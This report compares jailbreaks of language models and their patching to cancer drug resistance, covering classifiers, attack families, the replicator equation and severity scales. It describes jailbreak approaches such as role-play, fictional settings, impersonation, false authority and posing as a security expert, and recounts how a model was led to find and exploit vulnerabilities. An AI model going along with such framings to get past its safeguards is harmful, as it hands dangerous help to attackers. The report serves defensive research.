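# Jailbreaks and safeguards as selection on a population of attacks: what cancer drug resistance predicts and where the comparison fails

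## What is being compared with what?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can provide information about chemistry, biology and computer security that is useful to both students and criminals, so their developers add safeguards to block requests for dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give that help anyway. When developers learn of a jailbreak, they usually block it, and after a while somebody finds another kind that works.

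Cancer doctors see a similar cycle. A drug shrinks a tumour, a few cells survive because the drug does not harm them, and the tumour grows back from those cells. Biologists explain this by natural selection, and they can use mathematics to estimate when resistance will appear and how far a combination of drugs can prevent it. If selection also drives the jailbreak cycle, some of that mathematics may apply to safeguards.

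### Jailbreaks

After a reported jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, the company published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which sorts jailbreaks into three grades by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a probably harmless answer that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

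Papers differ on how many queries a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a majority. Both teams work at Anthropic, and both tested their defences by red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to measure and fix its weaknesses. The 2025 participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 participants faced eight questions, and the team recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. An attack that gets answers to six of the eight is universal by the paper's written definition, but the team used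 the word only for attacks that got all eight. Many other studies report only an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and obtain the harmful content.

Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because they could help an untrained person make a weapon. Such a person needs help with many separate steps and cannot check whether the answers are right. As Sharma and colleagues argue, they gain much only from a technique that reliably produces detailed answers for nearly all the steps.

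### Safeguard layers

Developers usually use several defences, or safeguard layers. Sharma and colleagues compare these layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice should line up with a solid part of the next.

One layer of safeguards is built into the model through refusal training, in which the developer adjusts the model until it declines dangerous requests by itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

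Other layers around the model include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a request, a response or both and decide whether to block. An input classifier reads the request before the model replies. After each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply, an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. Material that looks innocent in isolation can get past either one, so Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request that prompted it. It took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers.

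Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it block more jailbreaks, but also causes more false refusals, in which it blocks harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues first decided how many refusals they would accept, then set their exchange classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably benign, a zone it calls the safety margin.

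A linear probe is a very cheap classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. At each token it calculates

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fixed in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. During training Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over a run of consecutive tokens, which stops one odd word from condemning a whole reply.

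The final system screens all traffic with a probe and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. This design uses one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An attack that the first stage fails to flag never reaches the second, so the two stages count as one layer in the comparison with drugs.

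Account monitoring covers a longer period and looks at users. OpenAI searches for misuse after the fact and has its models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies use.

A patch is a change that a developer makes to a model or classifier to block a known jailbreak. For example, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and it blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged benign requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure doesn't measure protection against other techniques.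 Patching also works only if the developer still runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer cannot patch those copies.

### How a drug selects resistant cells

A mutation is a change in a cell's DNA. Some mutations let a cell ignore the signals that normally limit its growth, and its daughter cells inherit them when it divides. All the cells descended from one such ancestor form a clone. As the clone grows, new mutations split it into subclones. *Nothing in cancer makes sense except…* (Greaves, 2018) describes a path from one mutant cell to a malignant clone of about 10¹¹ cells. This path can take a few months or several decades, and it usually branches like a family tree.

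In UCSF's *Evolution of Cancer Can Shed Light on Drug Resistance*, the cancer biologist Carlo Maley says that natural selection requires variation in a population, and that the variation must be heritable and affect fitness, which is roughly how many descendants a member leaves. A drug changes which cells are fit by killing the sensitive ones, while resistant cells keep dividing with fewer competitors. Every cancer therapy Maley knows of selects for resistance.

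Resistance can exist before treatment or arise during it. There is direct evidence for the first case. Greaves reports that tumours which return after a highly targeted drug carry mutations at the site where the drug binds, and that researchers have sometimes traced those cells back to tissue from before the patient took the drug. In those cases, the mutations already existed and the drug killed the cells that lacked them. The physician William Pao explains in Ghose's *Cancer's Escape Routes* that such cells are likely because tumours contain so many cells. A tumour of 10¹⁰ cells will probably develop some kind of resistance, and a drug that kills 99.9% of them still leaves ten million. Those survivors can mutate further, so resistance can also arise during treatment.

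The clinical terms "intrinsic" and "acquired" resistance classify resistance by how the tumour responds to treatment, rather than by when the resistant clone arose. A tumour that first shrinks and later returns has acquired resistance, even if the resistant clone was present when treatment began.

Greaves also lists cells that escape without a mutation, either by routing their growth signals around the blocked protein or by staying dormant during treatment. Treatment can still work when some cells are resistant. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, every cancer cell carries the mutation that the drug targets, and the clone has little genetic diversity. Resistant mutants occur before treatment, yet many patients stay in remission or return to it after switching to a related drug. The variety of escape routes in a tumour can matter as much as whether any exist.

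### The mapping

| In a tumour | In attacks on a model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Attack (one attempt with a given technique) | Fair. A cell copies itself; a person or program has to copy an attack. |
| Clone | Attack family | Partly weak. Descent defines a clone; a shared reason for working defines a family. |
| Drug | Safeguard layer | Good, for as long as the layer stays the same. |
| Dose | Classifier threshold | Weak. Retraining can improve a classifier at any threshold. |
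| Toxicity | False refusals | Weak. The harm falls on different people, and retraining can reduce it. |
| Tumour size | Number of attempts | Weak. Attempts come in sequence, and attackers learn from them. |

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work for the same reason, so the same fix tends to stop them all. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) instead sorts 19 attacks into three categories by the access an attacker needs and how the attacker produces the prompt, and a single fix might well stop attacks from two of those categories. Two people can also invent the same trick independently. Similarly, Greaves notes that separate branches of one cancer often acquire mutations in the same gene. A family is therefore closer to "all cells with this resistance mechanism" than to a clone in the strict sense.

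A higher drug dose kills more cancer cells but harms the patient more, much as a stricter classifier threshold stops more attacks but annoys more users. The comparison is limited because a developer can retrain a classifier while it is in use, but an oncologist cannot redesign a drug molecule halfway through a course of treatment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. The number of biology requests that the system diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use ones. The two also differ in who is harmed, since a patient bears the toxicity of treatment for their own disease, whereas a false refusal affects someone who had no part in any attack.

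The last row is also weak because mutations occur without regard to the drug, while a person reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. A thousand attempts by an expert may therefore test more promising variations than a far larger number of random changes. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their older pair of classifiers, red-teamers sent only 695,000 queries, compared with 10¹⁰ cells, and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities.

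The distinction between resistance that exists before treatment and resistance that develops during it applies rather better to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it compares its tests of two systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took ten minutes and used a weakness that was already public, while jailbreaking the second took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack. A technique that circulated before the safeguard is like a resistant cell that was in the tumour before the drug, and the new attack is like resistance that develops under treatment. However, the institute compared two different systems, so its figures do not show how one population of attacks changed over time.

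Cross-resistance, a single change that protects a cell from two or more drugs, corresponds to a shared bypass, a single technique that defeats two or more safeguard layers. The cost of resistance is what a resistant cell loses when the drug is absent, such as growth speed. Its nearest counterpart is the jailbreak tax, the loss in answer quality that a jailbreak itself causes. The match is loose because a jailbreak causes this loss whenever it is used, whether or not there is a safeguard to defeat.

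### Why the attack is the thing selected

In this comparison, the population of attacks corresponds to the tumour and the safeguards to the drug. Nobody plans the overall stock of attacks; many people try many things, drop what fails, and reuse and pass on what works. The model is not the tumour here, although people may say that models "evolve resistance" to jailbreaks, because a model becomes harder to jailbreak when its developer studies a weakness and changes the system on purpose.

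Examples of jailbreak reuse are easy to find. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers also plan for reuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes retests of GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreak severity gives the full score for discoverability to any technique that is already public.

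Selection can also act on models, for example when developers train many variants and keep only those that score well. Here it acts on attacks, which survive or disappear depending on whether someone else's model lets them through.

### Earlier comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between jailbreaks and drug resistance in tumours. This report draws its comparison from the separate literatures on each, and the table is an inference from both. Developers more often compare jailbreaks to software bugs, though Anthropic says bugs are generally easier to find and patch. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to biology in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, where he describes attackers and defenders as co-evolving.

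The nearest biological comparison is with immunity. *From static to adaptive* (2025) borrows the idea of immune memory for a jailbreak detector. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in their position paper *R²AI*, which the machine-learning conference ICML later listed as *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*. They want AI systems to acquire safety as a body acquires immunity, through constant exposure to attacks. A fast model would filter familiar threats, a slower one would reason about unfamiliar ones, and a simulated attacker would keep testing both.

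The immunity comparison focuses on the defender, while the cancer comparison focuses on the attacks. Sun and colleagues say explicitly that they mean improving one persistent system rather than competition within a population, where many systems would be bred and the unsafe ones discarded. This fits the view of a patched model as something its developer repairs.

Their formal argument is an induction. If a system is safe at the start, and every upgrade of a safe system yields another safe system, then the system stays safe for good. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. An upgrade that stops today's attacks can meet that assumption only if it also stops the attacks that people try next.

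## Do jailbreaks really undergo selection?

People choose which attacks to try next partly by what has worked for others. If that influence is strong enough, natural selection is a fair description of how jailbreaks change. Carlo Maley's conditions for selection, as UCSF reported them, are variation, inheritance and an effect on fitness. There is good evidence that attacks vary and that people copy them. The evidence that people choose which attacks to copy by how well they work is weaker, because researchers can see what people post online but rarely what they send to a model.

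### Variation

Much of the field evidence comes from 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. They then counted the single-character edits needed to turn each jailbreak into each other one, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to group the linked prompts into 131 clusters. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. Prompts in the 11 largest used approaches such as role-play, fictional settings and false claims of authority.

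*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) instead sorted attacks by technique, using dialogues from a red-teaming contest. One family, impersonation and fiction, appeared in 696 dialogues (51%), and the other techniques fell into six more families.

A more diverse population of cancer cells is more likely to include a resistant clone. Maley found that patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous condition, were more likely to develop cancer if their abnormal cells were genetically diverse. By the same reasoning, a large and varied stock of jailbreaks is more likely to include one that a new safeguard misses.

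### Inheritance

Shen and colleagues traced some jailbreaks from site to site. The oldest large cluster, a kind of role-play, first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and a month later people were posting variants in other Reddit forums and on Discord. Jailbreaks reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving the jailbreaks they shared for more than 100 days, and one Discord account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, quickly moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. But 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once.

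Serious attackers also copy jailbreaks. In January 2025 Google reported on misuse of its Gemini model. According to Computer Weekly, the company saw a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) describes one group that tried several public prompts to get the same piece of malicious code. SC Media says that attackers often copied and pasted their jailbreaks from online sources, and that the jailbreaks failed. These attackers chose jailbreaks by reputation, which can last after the weakness a jailbreak exploited is gone.

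The same approach appears in different places in more recent traffic. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a Chinese state-backed group that had Gemini play a cybersecurity expert. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes another group doing much the same and says attackers often use this approach. Attackers may be copying one another, but the idea is simple enough that many people could have had it independently. Inheritance is clearer in the underground trade that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February, in which sellers offer what they call their own AI model but secretly run a jailbroken commercial one. Every customer of such a service reuses the seller's jailbreak, probably without seeing it.

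### What exactly do people copy?

The unit that people copy could be the exact text of a prompt, the technique behind it, or a combination of techniques. Texts are the easiest to count, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a patch will do. In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the prompts Shen and colleagues had collected. It refused even to do a simple sum when one of the old prompts contained the question, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the prompts themselves. When the researchers reworded the prompts automatically, average success rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, so the update had not fully blocked the underlying techniques.

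Clustering by text would also put a thorough rewrite of an old jailbreak in a different cluster, even if the rewrite worked for the same reason, so the 131 clusters probably represent fewer than 131 techniques.

Techniques can also be improved and combined. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise 47 published jailbreak methods using feedback from the models it attacked, and the methods' mean success rate rose from 18.8% to 47.3%. The experiment imposed selection by keeping only the improvements, so the result shows that jailbreak methods have enough heritable variation for selection to act on, but not that selection acts on them outside the experiment.

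The attack family is a more useful unit than the exact text for predicting the effect of a patch. A combination of techniques counts as its own family if it still works after a patch blocks one of those techniques.

### The replicator equation

Biologists use the replicator equation to calculate how selection changes the make-up of a population. For jailbreaks, it can be written as

new share = old share × success ÷ average success

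A family's share is its fraction of all attempts, and its success is the fraction of its attempts that work. Average success is the fraction of all attempts that work, so common families count for more. A family's share grows when its success is above average and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose family A makes up 90% of attempts and family B the other 10%. A patch cuts A's success to 2%, while B's stays at 20%. Average success is now 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, so B's new share is 10% × 20 ÷ 3.8, or about 53%. Repeating the calculation with the new shares gives B about 92%.

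| | Share of A | Share of B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the patch | 90% | 10% | 3.8% |
| One round later | 47% | 53% | 11.5% |
| Two rounds later | 8% | 92% | 18.5% |

Nobody invents anything in this example, but when B becomes common after the patch, a developer who had rarely noticed it might think attackers had invented it in response. Average success, shown in the last column, almost quintuples in two rounds although neither family improves, so a developer who measured it only on the first day would greatly overestimate the patch's effect.

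The speed depends on the ratio of the two success rates. After the patch, B works ten times as often as A, so the ratio of B to A grows tenfold each round, from 1:9 to 10:9 to 100:9. A tenfold gap is plausible because Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

Real attackers would probably switch more slowly, because the replicator equation assumes that everyone copies techniques in exact proportion to their success. If half of all attempts repeated the previous round's mix, B would reach 31% after one round and 57% after two. The equation also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Maley says the pace of evolution in tumours depends on the mutation rate, the number of cells that can keep dividing, how fast they divide, and how much advantage a mutation gives. The equation includes only the advantage. The speed of division corresponds to the length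 of a round, which for jailbreaks is the time people take to hear about a technique and try it. The 23-day delay in 2023 suggests that this could take weeks.

### Does success affect what people copy?

Jailbreak families differ in how often they succeed, from 9.4% for the weakest to 17.2% for the strongest in the contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* analysed. If those two families started out equally common and kept those rates, the stronger would be about 20 times as common after five rounds. Yet the impersonation and fiction family accounted for half the dialogues, even though it was not the most successful. People also choose techniques because they are familiar or easy to write, and the equation leaves those reasons out.

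Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread further. On average, their larger clusters of prompts appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, compared with two sources, two accounts and 42 days for the smaller clusters. This comparison is partly circular, since a cluster with more prompts will usually have more people posting them.

Their direct tests are better evidence. They asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 questions that OpenAI's policy barred it from answering. Prompts from the 11 largest clusters got answers 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from smaller clusters. The difference is small, especially since the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. But 67% of the prompts from large clusters succeeded more than four times in five, compared with 39% of the others. So the common jailbreaks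 did tend to work better, as selection predicts, although popular prompts may also have improved because more people worked on them.

The November 2023 update reversed the order. Success fell to 10.3% for the large clusters and 16.2% for the small ones, though three prompts from small clusters still worked more than 80% of the time. On average, the old jailbreaks now did worse than asking plainly, which still got answers to 42% of the questions.

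Much as in the worked example, the common attacks suddenly do worse than the rare ones, but the gap is much smaller. If the large clusters had started with 90% of attempts, their share under the equation would fall to 85% after one round and below half after five. The three surviving prompts would have increased their share much faster.

We don't know whether people switched, because the collection ends the following month. The oldest large cluster died out, and Shen and colleagues think OpenAI's repeated patching may be the reason. However, its last prompt appeared on 11 October, before the update, and the large clusters as a whole had worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in ways that these tests of fixed versions missed, or people may have got bored with the cluster's prompts.

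### Jailbreaks over time

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracks changes in the popularity of jailbreaks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. One prompt after another rose to dominate the daily samples. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The change was gradual enough for the detector to keep up by retraining every week on its own predictions. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This works only if each week's jailbreaks look like the previous week's. The detector caught 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset.

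Part of that apparent descent with modification comes from how the team built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day the team drew ten, weighting some draws by a prompt's total votes, to imitate novices, and others by how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users. The team then combined each one with a different harmful request. With so few underlying texts, one week's sample was bound to resemble the last. The remaining 900 came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

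Votes are also an imperfect measure of success. JailbreakChat listed the most popular prompts first, so a prompt with an early lead would have attracted more users, and therefore more votes, than an equally good one further down. Its lead could keep growing even with no difference in quality for selection to act on.

The JailbreakChat data may still illustrate the main lesson of the replicator equation. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. Piet and colleagues date each prompt to the day its votes peaked, so an old prompt can enter their dataset months late. If the site added nothing after May, every later change in this part of the data came from votes shifting among old prompts. Some of the jailbreaks the detector missed by December would then have been old ones that had become popular.

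Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue against the idea of an escalating arms race. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary messages in 2.2 million real conversations, using measures such as vocabulary, predictability and how well the text compresses, and found mostly negligible differences. In WildChat, the only dataset that let them study long-term change, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to updates by OpenAI.

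This is evidence against steady escalation, but we can conclude little about selection from it. In the worked example, B replaces A almost completely, and B could be the simpler of the two. Creo and colleagues also define jailbreaks very broadly, counting any toxic message as an attempt and any toxic reply to it as a success. An insult can therefore qualify, while a politely worded request for weapons advice may not.

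Shen and colleagues found that the jailbreaks people chose to post grew longer. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, and the average tended to rise when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But longer prompts were not reliably more successful, so the growth may be due more to people adding material to old prompts than to selection for what works.

### Posted jailbreaks and used jailbreaks

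The main objection is that public collections record what people post, which may differ from what attackers use. Much of what people post comes from amateurs and may never do any harm, while the jailbreaks that matter most may stay private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to share prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Public collections therefore date some jailbreaks months too late and miss any that never leak.

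Logs of real use are better, but researchers have few of them. When Piet and colleagues screened the WildChat conversations they used as a source of harmless requests, they found only 54 jailbreaks, and their method could catch only those that produced a toxic reply from a test model. Google can see far more traffic, but its reports cover the attackers it noticed, so they are least likely to include those whose jailbreaks work without setting off any alarm.

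The objection barely weakens the case for variation, because private jailbreaks can only add to the variety in public. The case for inheritance also holds up fairly well, since Google caught attackers pasting in public prompts, though it reported few examples. The objection seriously weakens the case for fitness, because the replicator equation tracks each attack family's share of attempts, and none of these studies measures those shares in real traffic before and after a patch. Selection probably acts on jailbreaks, but nobody has shown how strong it is compared with fashion, convenience and new invention.

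Selection can also act on jailbreaks that people keep secret, because they will still reuse the ones that work and drop the ones that fail, although outsiders can't observe this.

Developers could use their own logs to test whether jailbreaks undergo selection. They could identify the family that accounts for most successful attacks after a patch, then search for it in traffic from before the patch. If it was already there at a low level, selection could explain its rise. If it was absent from a large enough sample, somebody probably invented it or brought it in from elsewhere. Cancer researchers have made the same check with tissue taken before treatment.

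## What happens after a known jailbreak is patched?

A patch makes one family of attacks less successful and leaves the others about as successful as before. What happens next depends on which family the developer patched and whether attackers already have a replacement.

The cycle usually starts when somebody reports a jailbreak. The developer rates its severity, gathers training data, trains a new classifier or adjusts the model, releases the result and waits for the next report. In June 2026 Anthropic went through the whole cycle in about three weeks, and its newest models were offline for most of that time.

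### The Fable 5 patch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Its own teams, outside companies and the US and UK governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

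Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

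Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. In the company's later tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. By Anthropic's account, the technique reached only the safety margin.

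The government's letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the concern was about the models' cybersecurity abilities, and notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of search. It was reasonable to worry, because somebody had got past the safeguards within three days of launch and the model behind them was unusually dangerous. A technique that works on an easy task might also work on a hard one, or become part of a broader technique.

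Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported outputs were harmless, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have built from the technique. The company says, however, that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. That is hard to dispute, since by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious, in every system it had tested.

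The company then trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It didn't say what training data it used, but such a classifier generally needs harmless examples as well as attacks to learn the difference. The two were probably hard to tell apart here because the technique involved routine defensive work, which ordinary programmers also ask for. The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also wrongly blocked more routine coding requests. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

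Anthropic had warned of this kind of side effect. A spokesperson said that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats, according to a 10 June story about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the safeguards before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, the centre judged both "extraordinarily strong", which suggests the patch closed one gap without changing overall protection much. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively and to tell the government about malicious activity.

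To find the next jailbreak, Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit candidates through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 after its return. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), it reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. We can learn little about the patch from this result, because testers had found no universal jailbreak before it either.

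### Choosing which attacks to select against

Patches take staff time and can increase false refusals, so developers can't patch everything. When they rate a jailbreak's severity, they are in effect choosing which attacks to select against.

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks on four axes. The right-hand column of this table adds an inference about what each axis means for selection.

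| Axis | A high score means | Importance for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak helps even experts do more than existing tools allow | How much harm each success does |
| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks or targets | How much harm it does, and how many attackers have a use for it |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models to use it | How many people can copy it |
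| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | How soon it can spread |

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

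Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that does the same today rates zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By the same logic, Amazon's technique would have scored at or near zero, since weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic still patched it within weeks, accepting more false refusals as a result, because the export controls had made a patch urgent. Anthropic wants a shared scale partly so that governments and developers can agree on which jailbreaks require action.

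Developers using a scale like this would leave most low-scoring attacks alone. That is sensible for any one attack, but it leaves attackers with a stock of working techniques. Some may become more dangerous without changing, because a jailbreak can unlock more harmful help from a more capable model. Developers would therefore need to rate old jailbreaks again whenever they release a stronger model.

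Developers can also rate only the attacks they know about, and Anthropic's scale gives no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. Developers would then tend to patch public techniques sooner than confidential ones. This makes sense if the confidential techniques stay confidential, but somebody else may find them independently.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own framework. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's axes. He compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software bugs. In July, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had examined CVSS and related systems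 for lessons that could apply to Anthropic's draft. One of these systems, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a bug. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would help developers patch the families most likely to spread.

A common scale might also settle arguments between developers and the people who report jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of reports, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has a stake in the argument because he leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to developers. But if he is right, the developer alone usually decides which reported attacks survive.

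### How biologists settled the question for bacteria

When a new jailbreak appears soon after a patch, it may have existed before the patch, or someone may have created it in response. Biologists once faced the same question about bacteria. When a virus attacks a flask of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells die, but it often turns cloudy again as resistant cells multiply. Some biologists thought contact with the virus made a few cells resistant, while others thought those cells were already resistant and the virus killed the rest.

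Testing individual cells couldn't settle the matter, because a researcher can only learn whether a cell is resistant by exposing it to the virus, and a survivor's descendants are resistant on either theory. Luria and Delbrück devised an indirect method, now called the fluctuation test, in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943). They started many separate cultures with 50 to 500 bacteria each, let them grow, spread them on plates covered with virus, and counted the surviving colonies.

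If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. The counts should follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean.

If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the number of resistant cells in a culture depends on when the mutations happened. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, give the example of a culture that doubles ten times. A mutation in the first doubling leaves up to 1,024 resistant cells, while one after the eighth leaves four. Early mutations are rare because there are few cells to mutate, so most cultures should have few resistant cells and an occasional culture should have a very large number, called a "jackpot".

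| | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

The ten samples varied only as much as chance would predict, so the counting method was reliable. The separate cultures varied far more. Twenty-nine had no resistant bacteria and four had more than 200. If the virus had caused the resistance, the chance of a given culture having no resistant bacteria would have been e⁻²⁸·⁶, or less than one in a trillion.

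Luria and Delbrück also used the cultures with no resistant bacteria to estimate how often resistance arises. If cultures average m mutations each, a fraction e⁻ᵐ of them should have none. A third had none, so m was about 1.1. With 240 million bacteria in each culture, that is about three mutations per billion cell divisions.

*Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) compared three explanations for the bacteria's resistance: mutation before contact with the virus, resistance caused by contact, and a mixture of both. Luria and Delbrück's data clearly ruled out contact as the only cause, but the mixture fitted about as well as mutation alone, so the virus may have caused some of the resistance. The choice of bacteria also mattered because, as Greenspan and Kukan point out, the strain happened to lack a working CRISPR system, which many other bacteria use to acquire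 immunity to viruses they meet.

Pressure can also speed up mutation without directing it. *What is mutation?* describes how stresses such as starvation make bacteria mutate more often. A patch might similarly prompt more attackers to look for a way around it, without directing their search.

### What would settle it for jailbreaks?

Jailbreaks allow a more direct test, because a researcher can save one and try it on a new system. Before releasing a patch, a developer could save a large random sample of successful attacks, then run them unchanged against the patched system. Any that still worked must have existed before the patch.

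To measure how many new attacks people create in response to a patch, the developer could hire two equally skilled red teams, one to keep attacking the old system and one to attack the patched system. The developer would then test both teams' new attacks on the patched system. Successes from the first team, which never saw the patch, would show how many replacements appear regardless of the patch. Any extra successes from the second team would be a response to it.

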